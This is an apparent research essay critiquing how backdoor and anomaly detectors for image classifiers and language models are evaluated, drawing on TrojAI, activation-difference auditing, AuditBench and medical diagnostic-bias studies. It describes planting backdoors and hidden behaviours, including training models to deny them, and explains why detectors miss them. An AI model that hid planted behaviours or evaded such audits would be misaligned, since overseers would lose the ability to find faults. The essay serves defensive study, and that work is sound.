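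Among 12 models that differ only by seed, a drop of about 0.3 points in validation accuracy would usually stand out. If several of the six backdoored models had lost close to a full point, simply comparing their accuracy with the reference models' would have detected more of them than Integrated Gradients, which found only one.

### One false alarm in thirteen

With only 12 reference models, a normal model will fairly often score higher than all of them by chance. If a thirteenth normal model is trained and scored in the same way as the other 12, each of the 13 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new model will therefore score highest, and count as detected, 1 time in 13, or 7.7%.

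Conformal inference is a family of methods that turn almost any score into an error rate by ranking it among the scores of normal examples. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) defines a new example's p-value as the number of reference examples that look at least as unusual, plus 1, divided by the total number of reference examples plus 1. This is the probability that a normal example would look at least this unusual. With 12 reference models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/13, so no suspect can reach the customary threshold of 5%. Reaching it would take at least 19 reference models, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would take at least 99.

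The rate of one in 13 is an average over all the reference sets someone might have trained. Bates and colleagues warn that a researcher with an "unlucky" reference set may consistently get more false alarms. The chance that a set of 12 has a false-alarm rate above 20% is 0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 7%. A researcher who never tests any other normal models can't tell whether theirs is one of those sets.

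Ranking also shows which detections could easily be luck. If the six backdoored models' scores were no different from normal ones, the highest of all 18 scores would belong to one of the six with probability 6/18. A useless method would therefore have a one-in-three chance of detecting at least one backdoor, so the single backdoor that Integrated Gradients detected is very weak evidence that it can detect them.

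Caricatures detected all six models, and Integrated Gradients detected four spurious-cue models. Luck is not a plausible explanation for either result. If these models' scores were no different from normal, the chance of all six outscoring all 12 reference models would be 1 in 18,564, and the chance of all four doing so would be 1 in 1,820.

Caricatures detected only one of the four spurious-cue models, and a useless method would do at least that well a quarter of the time. But one of the four was trained with the added mark on every image, which greatly reduced its validation accuracy. If Caricatures detected that model, the detection was probably real.

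These calculations all assume that new models differ from the reference models only by seed. A harmless model trained with a different recipe has its own shift δ, which the score cannot distinguish from the effect of an anomaly. If the reference models differ only by seed, an unusual learning rate could in principle look as suspicious as a backdoor.

Using reference models that differ only by random seed may have helped some methods in the detection test. Denain and Steinhardt took the adversarially trained models and the models trained with random noise from other researchers' collections, and those researchers may have used slightly different training settings. The mildest adversarially trained model was trained on images with changes far too small to see. Integrated Gradients and caricatures detected it, while the other three methods did not. The two methods may have detected a real effect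 of the adversarial training or another difference in the training settings.

### A model's distance to itself

The one-in-13 rate holds only if the new model and the reference models are scored in the same way. Bates and colleagues ensure this by using some of the normal examples to build the score and different ones for the ranking. Denain and Steinhardt use the same 12 models for both, which slightly biases the formula as printed.

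The numerator of the formula averages the suspect's distances to the 12 reference models. If the suspect is itself a reference model, one of those distances is its distance to itself, which is zero, so the average is only 11/12 of its average distance to the other 11. The reference models' scores average exactly 11/12, or about 0.917, on every photograph, whatever distance the test uses. A new normal model would score about 1.

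The bias does more damage when the reference models' scores are more alike. If normal scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bias of 0.083 would raise the false-alarm rate from 7.7% to about 15%. If the standard deviation were 0.05, about half of new normal models would outscore the whole reference set.

A program can fix this by leaving out the zero and dividing by 11, which brings the reference models' average score back to 1. Comparing each of the 13 models with the other 12 would treat them all alike and make the false-alarm rate exactly one in 13.

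The printed formula does not show which version Denain and Steinhardt's program used. Their public code, released as *auditing-vis* by the GitHub account js-d, has separate scripts for calculating the anomaly scores and for turning them into final results. Readers can check quickly using the anomaly scores in the data archive for *Auditing Visualizations*. The program counted the zeros if the 12 normal models' scores on a photograph average 0.917, and left them out if the scores average 1.

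The archive lists no other normal models held back for testing, and Denain and Steinhardt report no false-alarm rate. They could not have measured one from the 12 reference models alone, because each reference model is one of the 12 and so cannot outscore all of them.

The four models with blurred faces or a missing class can partly stand in for the missing normal models, because they behave almost normally. None of the five methods detected any of them when LPIPS used AlexNet. If counting the zeros had been enough to make every new model look anomalous, these four would have been detected too. So either the program left the zeros out, or the normal scores varied enough to outweigh the bias. The bias also cannot easily explain why caricatures detected all six backdoored models but none of these four.

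The VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS produced some detections among these four models. But four models, five methods and two versions make 40 attempts, and with a one in 13 chance of success for each, about three would succeed even if the pictures contained no trace of the anomalies. Scoring a few dozen new ResNet-50s, trained with the same settings and new seeds, would show how many detections to expect from normal models.

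## Detection tests with wider and narrower comparison models

Published tests of backdoor detectors use anything from hundreds of varied image classifiers to a single model closely related to the suspect as their normal models. Methods that compare models weight by weight generally do much better when all the models started from the same weights, which supports Denain and Steinhardt's concern. But other methods work well even when the normal models vary a lot, and in one language-model test, switching to a less closely related comparison model made no significant difference.

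### The TrojAI rounds

The largest of these tests come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that the programme's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds, the testers published a labelled set of clean and backdoored models, which teams used to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen.

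The first rounds used image classifiers. The testers pasted objects such as traffic signs onto street photographs, and the trigger was a coloured polygon or a filter that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some triggers worked on only one category of sign.

The clean models differed in much more than random seed. In the February 2021 round, they varied in architecture, number of categories, background photographs, length of training and the amount of fog and rain in the images. NIST's analysts estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, and they had around 300 to analyse.

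Detection worked well despite this variety. In the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best results from trigger inversion had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model switch to a particular answer. The search needs no normal models for comparison because it looks for the backdoor directly, but normal models still help interpret what it finds. One team trained a classifier to distinguish real triggers from harmless patterns, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

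TrojAI's clean models were probably still less varied than the models people can download. A badly trained classifier that keeps mistaking one category for another looks much like a backdoored one. Reese and colleagues write that such false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. The testers therefore required their models to be accurate. They left out another 28,235 models, which either missed the accuracy requirement or were spares.

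Even with this filter, clean models could look suspicious. In a 2024 round on classifiers that detect Windows malware, five of the better detectors correctly classified roughly 83% of the backdoored models but only 28% of the clean ones. They did slightly worse on the less accurate clean models. Their average AUROC was 0.72, so to some extent they ranked backdoored models above clean ones, and a different threshold would have prevented some of the false alarms.

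### Familiar and unfamiliar architectures

NIST's analysts also found that, in the February 2021 round, the choice of architecture changed the accuracy of the 14 best detectors by only about half a percentage point on average.

The differences were larger for some teams in the September 2022 round. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50s, 77% of the vision transformers and 67% of the MobileNets. Another team's detectors correctly classified 83% of the ResNet-50s, 76% of the vision transformers and 84% of the MobileNets. All three architectures were in the training set, so these figures show how well the detectors handled variety that their makers had prepared them for, not how they would do on a new architecture.

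In a harder test, NIST took the detectors that teams had submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from all three rounds. Many did badly outside their own round. One team's December detectors, for example, did well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. Another team improved with each round, and by February some of its detectors did well on the February and August models and reasonably on the December ones.

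These results show that a detector can depend heavily on the models its makers used to build it, but they don't show which models matter. Each round had both new clean models and new backdoored ones, so a detector could have failed because the clean models were unfamiliar, because the backdoors were unfamiliar, or both. NIST later tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, but the detectors could not load the newer files.

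### Shared starting weights

In the early image rounds, every TrojAI model started from its own random weights. In later rounds, the testers often fine-tuned a public model instead. Reese and colleagues write that using a single starting model made detection "significantly easier", because a detector could examine how each model had changed from it. This is their judgement from running the tests, not the result of an experiment that varied only the starting weights.

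Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, give figures that help to show the size of the effect. Their detector never runs the suspect model. It treats the model's weights as a long list of numbers and works as follows:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, ideally about 50.
2. If they all came from a known starting model, subtract its weights from theirs.
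3. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that blocks with large numbers don't dominate.
4. Find the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, then the 1,000 most useful individual weights in those blocks.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

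The method works only if the weight at a given position, such as the 5,000th, has a similar function in every model. This is roughly true of models that share starting weights, but not of models that started from different random weights, because their neurons can be in different orders.

To deal with this, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each block from smallest to largest. The lists (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). Sorting removes the effect of the neurons' order, but it also discards each weight's original position. The table gives the AUROC with and without sorting.

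| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

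The models with random starting weights come from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 academic competition, and those with shared starting weights come from TrojAI's September 2022 round. Sorting raises the average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.94 for the models with random starting weights and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.85 for those with shared starting weights.

Here too, how much reference models that differ only by seed vary depends on the measure. If the seed determines the starting weights, the models differ greatly when a detector compares their weights position by position, but much less when it compares sorted weights. The 12 reference models in the ImageNet visualization test could have had very similar accuracies and still been useless as a reference set for the unsorted version of this method.

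Shared starting weights can't explain everything in the table. The two groups of models did different tasks, and the competition's organisers had designed their backdoors to be hard to detect. The CIFAR-100 models had random starting weights, yet the unsorted method separated them perfectly. It also achieved AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.89 in two TrojAI rounds on small game-playing models that started from random weights. Some backdoors are evidently easy to find in the weights even when the models' neurons are in different orders.

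Huster and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, which they trained from random weights using two architectures and two triggers. Within each architecture, the backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones (90% or 93%, depending on the architecture), so accuracy could not be used to identify them. Detection from unsorted weights was again poor, while sorted weights gave an AUROC above 0.95 with a detector trained on only 20 models. When they trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, sorted weights still gave an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detector had learned something common to both kinds of backdoor.

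Knowing the starting model helped a little more. In three TrojAI rounds with fine-tuned models, leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90, 0.99 to 0.97, and 0.97 to 0.90. The models shared starting weights with or without the subtraction, so the drop measures only the benefit of knowing those weights.

The method failed in TrojAI's February 2023 round, which used object detection networks. Its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, while trigger inversion reached 0.93 on the same models. The published models in that round came from a different distribution than the sealed ones and had different triggers. The example models used to train a detector need to resemble the models it will be tested on, and they may not, whether the set is wide or narrow.

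Another detector, from a TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, compares parts of the suspect model with each other by adding up the last-layer weights for each category. A backdoor that sends every image with the trigger to one category tends to make that category's total unusually large, so the detector checks whether one total is an outlier. In principle this needs no other models, but the totals naturally vary more in some architectures and datasets than in others, and the team recommends setting the threshold with a large collection of clean and backdoored models. The spread among normal models therefore affects this test too, but only in deciding how large an outlier must be for the detector to flag the model.

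### Comparing a language model with its base

Someone checking a language model often knows which public model it was fine-tuned from. This base model is usually even more similar to the model being checked than a model trained from a new seed would be. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, so each neuron still corresponds to the same neuron in the base model, and researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's without matching neurons first.

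Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 language models that researchers had trained to have an unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking a cake. Six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine and investing, and six played a guessing game that required keeping a word secret. The last had learned to express a love of cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers.

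The team ran 10,000 ordinary web passages through each model and through its version from before this training. They recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged the differences at each position. They turned each average into a list of related words. They also added an average to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. With its activations altered this way, the cat-loving model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about "cozy cat coffee".

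To test how useful the activation results were, GPT-5 was given them and allowed to ask the two models five questions before guessing what the training had been for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. With the results and no questions, it still identified 82%.

This test has only one comparison model, so it cannot divide a difference by the spread among normal models. Any fine-tuned model will differ from its base, so a difference alone does not show that something is wrong. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace in the team's experiments, which suggests that the method would not flag every fine-tuned model. However, models adapted to a special subject had partly detectable traces. A harmless model that a company had trained on its own cake recipes might look much like the one with false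 beliefs about baking.

Minder and colleagues also tried a more distant comparison model. Chat models are usually trained at length on general text, then more briefly to hold conversations. For five sets of false facts in each of two model families, the team replaced the chat model used for comparison with the version from before conversation training, so the difference between the two models also included all the effects of learning to chat. The traces became weaker, but GPT-5's scores did not change significantly.

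Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the normal model, since the suspect models and their planted facts stayed the same. The result goes against the idea that a more distant comparison always makes detection much harder. The evidence is limited, though, because the scores ran only from 1 to 5, there were just ten suspect models, and their traces were so strong that they may have remained detectable even if the test had become less sensitive. Replacing one comparison model with another is also different from widening a group of them.

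### How realistic the planted behaviours are

The way researchers planted the behaviour had a much larger effect. Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a kind of overfitting. They reasoned that because every training document was about the same subject, the model learned to represent that subject constantly in its activations. To check, they replaced the part of the activations that contained the trace with the corresponding part from the base model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them also became better at predicting unrelated text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third had changed so much during training that almost any such replacement harmed it.

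Minder and colleagues then mixed unrelated web text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average score no longer exceeded 2, the score for recognising the general subject, in any setting they tried. The models sometimes learned the false facts less firmly too, especially a small Llama model, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers recommend using as much unrelated data as possible when planting behaviours for research, provided that the model still learns them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models that pick up a behaviour during ordinary, varied training.

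Sheshadri and colleagues took this warning into account when they built AuditBench, the collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours. They cite the finding about readable traces as a reason for planting the behaviours by more than one method. Half of the conversations they used to demonstrate a behaviour were ordinary, so that the models would act normally most of the time. Many models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which the researchers considered unrealistic, so they trained the models not to.

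The investigator's success still varied greatly between behaviours. Using only chat, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to the user in only 17. With the best tool, its success rate reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. These differences can't come from the choice of base model, because all 56 models started from the same version of Llama. But AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate for normal models, so it can't show whether more varied normal models would make the behaviours harder to find.

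TrojAI's language-model rounds also show that detection depends heavily on the planted behaviour. The testers made all of these models by fine-tuning existing ones. In the April 2024 round, two teams reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00. The backdoors had left an obvious sign. A model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would nearly always continue "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". For the October 2024 round, the testers planted broader changes in behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising an invented product, and no detector reached an AUROC of 0.6. The April round had only 12 sealed models, which makes a perfect score less impressive, but that alone can't explain such a large fall.

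### Language models that differ only by seed

A seed-only reference set of language models could be narrow or quite wide, depending on which stage of training the seed affects.

For the long first stage, the best evidence is *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of language models, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. *PolyPythias* compares the models' performance, internal activations and weights during training, and concludes that training is largely stable from seed to seed, with some exceptions. Most models in such a set would therefore be fairly similar, but an occasional odd run could raise the threshold for detection. Ten models are also few for a reference set, since ranking a suspect model against them gives a false-alarm rate of one in 11.

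Fine-tuning can produce more variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models with different seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks. Both the overall scores and the answers to individual questions varied significantly with the seed. This agrees with the earlier results for BERT, whose accuracy could differ by many points between fine-tuning seeds.

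Fine-tuned models share starting weights, which makes it easy to compare their weights or activations directly. But their answers may still differ enough that a test based on behaviour would have trouble telling a small anomaly from the effect of a seed.

### What varied in each test

The tests in the table are not ranked by difficulty, because they use different kinds of model, different anomalies and different measures of success.

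| Test | What varied among the normal models | What researchers planted | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI images, February 2021 | Architecture, categories, images, training settings and random starting weights | Coloured shapes or filters as triggers | AUROC up to 0.93 with trigger inversion |
| TrojAI images, September 2022 | Three architectures and various settings, with shared starting weights for each architecture | Coloured shapes or filters as triggers | AUROC 0.99 with unsorted weights |
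| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Random starting weights, with one architecture per task | Backdoors designed to be hard to detect | AUROC 0.44 to 1.00 unsorted, 0.87 to 1.00 sorted |
| Clothing classifiers (Huster and colleagues) | Random starting weights, compared within one architecture | Two kinds of trigger | Poor unsorted, AUROC above 0.95 sorted |
| TrojAI object detection, February 2023 | Three architectures, with different distributions for the published and sealed models | Triggers that also differed between the two sets | AUROC 0.52 with unsorted weights, 0.93 with trigger inversion |
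| TrojAI language models, April 2024 | Fine-tuning from existing models | Fixed trigger phrases and responses | AUROC 1.00 |
| TrojAI language models, October 2024 | Fine-tuning from existing models | Trigger phrases that changed the kind of answer | AUROC below 0.6 |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Nothing: one comparison model per suspect | False facts, bad advice, a secret word, love of cats | General purpose identified for 91% |
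| Same method, more distant comparison model | Nothing: one comparison model, from before chat training | False facts | No significant change in scores |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No normal models in the scoring | 14 hidden behaviours | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

None of these studies varied only the breadth of the normal models. The TrojAI rounds changed both the normal models and the backdoors. The comparison of random and shared starting weights used different tasks, and Minder and colleagues replaced a single comparison model instead of widening a set.

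A direct test would score the same backdoored models against several reference sets, some narrow and some varied, all of equal size to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Researchers could run part of this experiment with TrojAI's published image classifiers by drawing one reference set from a single architecture and another from several. These classifiers are less suitable for a reference set that differs only by seed, because their training settings also vary.

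## What a pass and a failure show

Denain and Steinhardt built their test to be easy, so they regard a pass as weak evidence for a method and a failure as strong evidence against it. They are right to distrust the passes. Passes on the stark anomalies are also suspect because those models came from other research groups, and at least some had different training settings. But the test may not be easy for a method whose pictures vary a lot between seeds, so a failure may be weaker evidence against that method.

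### Why an easy test is lopsided

Here, a good method is one that would catch corrupt models in real use. Imagine that 95% of good methods and 70% of bad ones pass an easy test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is good by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. Someone who gave the method a 50% chance of being good before the test would give it 58% after a pass and 14% after a failure.

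On a hard test, which perhaps 50% of good methods and 10% of bad ones pass, the same person's confidence that the method is good would rise to 83% after a pass and fall only to 36% after a failure. A pass is now stronger evidence than a failure, the reverse of the easy test. So before treating a failure as strong evidence against a method, we need to know that the test was easy for that method.

### Different training settings

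The reference models all came from one training recipe, so a method could pass by detecting a harmless departure from that recipe instead of the planted anomaly.

Ten of the 24 anomalous models came from other groups, and these ten make up the three stark categories. The appendix to *Auditing Visualizations* gives the settings for several of them. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, assuming 1.28 million training images.

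| Models | Batch size | Passes through the images | Learning rate cut after | Weight updates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 300 | 90 | 30 and 60 passes | 384,000 |
| ℓ2 adversarial models | 512 | 90 | 30 and 60 passes | 225,000 |
| Stylized-image model | 256 | 60 | 20 and 40 passes | 300,000 |

The ℓ2 models are the four adversarially trained models for which the limit applied to the total change across an image's pixels. Their training used about 40% fewer weight updates than the reference models' training.

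Denain and Steinhardt play down the stylized model's shorter training in a footnote, noting that their normal models had almost reached their best accuracy after 60 passes. This is only partly reassuring, because models with the same accuracy can have quite different saliency maps. The learning rates are more reassuring, since the stylized model went through the same three learning-rate stages as the reference models, with each stage a third shorter.

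Training settings can affect saliency maps. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied 30,000 image classifiers that shared an architecture and a random seed but differed in their training settings, the reverse of a seed-only reference set. They made maps with four methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and measured how much each setting changed the maps and the predictions. To estimate how much of the effect on the maps came through the predictions, they shuffled the predictions and made the maps again. For some methods, the settings affected the maps directly, and much more than they affected the predictions. The predictions also had less influence on the maps in the best classifiers than in the worse ones. The classifiers were three-layer networks with about 5,000 weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller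 in a ResNet-50.

Training settings also leave traces in a network's weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained other classifiers to predict those settings from the weights. A short run of consecutive weights revealed a great deal about how a network had been trained. A backdoor detector that takes weights as input could therefore learn to recognise training settings instead of backdoors if its clean and backdoored examples were trained with different settings.

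This probably matters little for most of the stark anomalies in the 2022 results. The pictures from the models trained with random noise looked less normal as the noise increased, which a fixed difference in batch size would not explain. The stylized model can be identified by its low accuracy anyway.

Only Integrated Gradients and caricatures detected the mildest ℓ2 model, and this result is harder to interpret. The model's larger batch size was evidently not enough to trigger the other three methods, so they probably detected the stronger ℓ2 models because of the adversarial training. Caricatures detected all four ℓ2 models with AlexNet, but only three with VGG or SqueezeNet. Integrated Gradients detected the mildest model with all three versions of LPIPS, but it could have been responding to the batch size. Someone could test this by training a few ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs with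 a batch size of 512 and checking whether Integrated Gradients flags them.

None of this affects the other 14 models, which Denain and Steinhardt trained with the same settings as the reference models, so the batch size can't explain why caricatures detected all six backdoored models. But the result doesn't show that caricatures can distinguish a backdoor from a new batch size, because the test included no normal models with a new batch size.

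### When the seeds hide the anomaly

The two-thermometer example shows how a method can fail even though its pictures are accurate. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a gradient-based explanation of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is just the pair of weights. The models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) therefore have very different explanations, even when their answers are identical.

Suppose 12 seeds produce normal models whose first weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone then tampers with another model so that it relies mainly on the second thermometer, with weights of (0.2, 0.8). The explanation shows the tampering accurately, but the first weight is still within the normal range, so the test counts this as a miss.

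Something similar may have happened with Integrated Gradients, since the seed determined most of the content of its maps in the experiments on smaller networks. If so, the test was hard for this method, which would make its failure to detect five of the six backdoored models less damning and its detection of all four models with spurious cues more impressive. Seed noise is a less convincing explanation for the failures of last-layer Grad-CAM, whose maps varied much less between seeds. This is somewhat speculative, because the experiments on smaller networks differed from the detection test in several ways, and averaging over 50 photographs would have cancelled some of the noise.

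Whatever caused the failure, someone who relied on Integrated Gradients and these 12 reference models would have missed most of the backdoors. But Denain and Steinhardt interpret a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough to the anomaly, and that doesn't follow if seed noise could be hiding the anomaly. The cause matters to anyone trying to improve the method, because more photographs or a better way of summarising the maps might help a noisy method but would not help one whose maps contain no trace of the anomaly.

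One of the randomization checks by Adebayo and colleagues could help to tell these cases apart. It randomizes the weights of one layer and leaves the other layers alone. If the map hardly changes, the method is unlikely to detect a backdoor in that layer. If the map changes a lot, the method has met this minimum requirement, and seed noise becomes a more plausible explanation for a miss.

### Other reasons the test was easy

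Denain and Steinhardt name two other features that made their tests easier than real auditing. One is how they planted the backdoors. Three of the six backdoored models learned from data in which 30% to 50% of the images had the trigger and the attacker's label. An attacker who trains the model could poison that much of the data, but one who can only add images to someone else's dataset seldom could. Integrated Gradients detected only one backdoored model, so it missed at least two of these three.

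The localization test supplied the abnormal images. A real auditor would first have to think of the trigger or come across it by chance.

Integrated Gradients was very good at picking out triggered images, while caricatures were close to guessing at most of the seven layers. The results were reversed for detecting backdoored models. Someone using Integrated Gradients could therefore recognise a triggered image but would usually have no reason to look for one, while someone using caricatures would know that something was wrong with the model but often have little idea what the problem was.

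The localization results for missing classes are a better example of a damning failure. The abnormal images were photographs from the class the model had never seen, such as backpacks. Only 2 of the 33 AUROC values were above 0.7. Both were for the Welsh springer spaniel, which Denain and Steinhardt had included because they expected a missing dog breed to be harder to detect, since ImageNet has so many dogs.

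### Whether a score supports a claim

A benchmark is valid for a claim if its scores are good evidence for that claim. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark for language models, calls the link between scores and claim a warrant. In the detection test, the score is the share of planted anomalies that a method detects, and the claim people care about is that the method would help audit real models. The warrant is that the 12 reference models resemble the normal models an auditor would have, and that the planted anomalies resemble real faults.

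*Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of validity, two of which are especially useful here. Content validity is how well a test covers all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. The detection test has fairly good content validity for 2022 because it includes seven kinds of abnormal training, though all its models are image classifiers with one architecture. Ecological validity is how relevant a test is to real settings, and a seed-only reference set makes it weak.

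Repeating the test with new seeds would not fix that. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

A benchmark's design can also affect scores more than the concept it tests does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that, in some cases, benchmarks with a similar format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. A detection test has the same kind of problem if a method flags a model because of its batch size.

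The test is reasonably valid for a narrower claim, that an anomaly changes a ResNet-50's pictures more than a new seed does. This is useful to know about a method, but it falls far short of showing that the method can find a backdoor in a model from the internet.

### Healthy volunteers in medical studies

Medical researchers have measured how a comparison group that is too healthy affects a test's accuracy. They often express accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a person without it does. If 80% of people with the disease test positive and 80% of people without it test negative, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8), or 16.

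*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of medical tests. Some studies had compared people known to be ill with a separate control group, while others had tested the patients a doctor would normally see. Diagnostic odds ratios were three times as high in the first design as in the second (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If its ratio were inflated threefold, the test in the example would appear to have a ratio of 48, as if it were right about 87% of people in each group instead of 80%.

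Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 other studies and separated out the most extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. Studies with that design had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patients, compared with 1.1 times for other designs with separate controls. This suggests that the inflation comes from choosing extreme groups rather than from recruiting cases and controls separately. However, only five studies used the extreme design, and the confidence interval for the 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so those studies alone can't establish that there was any inflation.

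Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that choosing the "sickest of the sick" makes a test seem to catch more illness than it would in practice, while choosing the "healthiest of the healthy" makes it seem to raise fewer false alarms. The detection test's design resembles both choices, because its reference models, which differ only by random seed, are unusually uniform controls, and its stark anomalies and heavily poisoned backdoors are severe cases.

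For example, the review *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* found that tests for one type of antibody to the virus caught 93.1% of infections in studies with separate controls and 83.2% in the rest. The false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 3.9%, respectively. A clinic that trusted the first set of studies would expect fewer than a fifth of the false alarms found in the second.

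The effect doesn't always appear. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, AI systems for detecting dying bone in the hip were slightly less accurate in studies with healthy controls than in studies whose controls had other diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving out the studies with control groups didn't materially change its results. All these reviews compare different studies, which may also differ in their patients and equipment.

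So the medical evidence makes it plausible that a seed-only reference set inflates a detection method's measured performance, but we can't use that evidence to estimate by how much, so it would be a mistake to divide the 2022 detection rates by three.

### Better tests and what they cost

*Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) defends easy comparisons in the early study of a new medical test, provided later evaluation resembles ordinary clinical use. A seed-only reference set could have the same role. It is simple to make and can rule out some poor methods, but the methods that pass should then face a harder test.

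One way to design a harder test is to define the ideal trial first. QUADAS-3, a tool for judging studies of medical tests released in February 2026, has reviewers do this before they assess any real trials (its structure is on the University of Bristol's website). For auditing, the ideal trial would use models as people encounter them in practice and compare each method's verdicts with which models are actually corrupt. Nobody has a dependable way to find that out, so researchers will have to keep planting anomalies, but they can choose much better normal models.

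I would start with benign variants, meaning harmless models with unusual training.

A test would treat harmless models trained with different settings as suspects and count how many a method wrongly flags. Some medical studies similarly use controls who have another condition instead of healthy ones. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* lists this as a design with an "alternative diagnosis". For the 2022 test, suitable variants would be models trained on ordinary photographs with a batch size of 512, or for only 60 passes. A handful of training runs would show whether the methods were reacting to the settings.

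It is hard to decide what counts as harmless, and researchers already disagree about adversarially trained models. Even the model trained on blurred faces is debatable. A company might blur faces to protect privacy, and an auditor might not want an alarm about that, but the blurring makes the model worse at recognising harmonicas.

The reference set can also include benign variants and other architectures. This would be closer to what an auditor has, and using existing collections of trained models could reduce the need to train new ones. But some methods don't transfer easily between architectures. Caricatures depict a particular layer, and the seven ResNet-50 layers in the 2022 test have no exact counterparts in a vision transformer. Downloaded reference models might also be corrupt, and testers would have no sure way to rule that out.

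Measuring a test's false-alarm rate requires held-out normal models, whichever reference set the test uses, and a precise estimate takes many training runs. If a test flagged none of 20 held-out models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

A plain accuracy baseline takes almost no extra work. The test would flag any model whose validation accuracy, overall or in one category, fell outside the normal range, then report how many of the remaining anomalies each transparency method caught. This would remove most of the easy successes. The baseline works less well where accuracy varies a lot between seeds or the test set is small, as in medical imaging. Sanchez and colleagues calculate that with a seed standard deviation of one percentage point and fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point difference between two classifiers has more than a 5%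 chance of favoring the worse one.

Results would also be easier to interpret if researchers reported them separately for reference sets of different breadth: new seeds only, then new settings, then new architectures. This would be a simple way to follow *EvalSafetyGap*'s recommendation that authors state which population their scores apply to and what decision the scores are meant to inform. A method that works with new settings but not with new architectures could still be useful to someone who has plenty of comparable ResNet-50s. Using 12 models at each of the three levels would require 36 reference models instead of 12, plus any held-out models.

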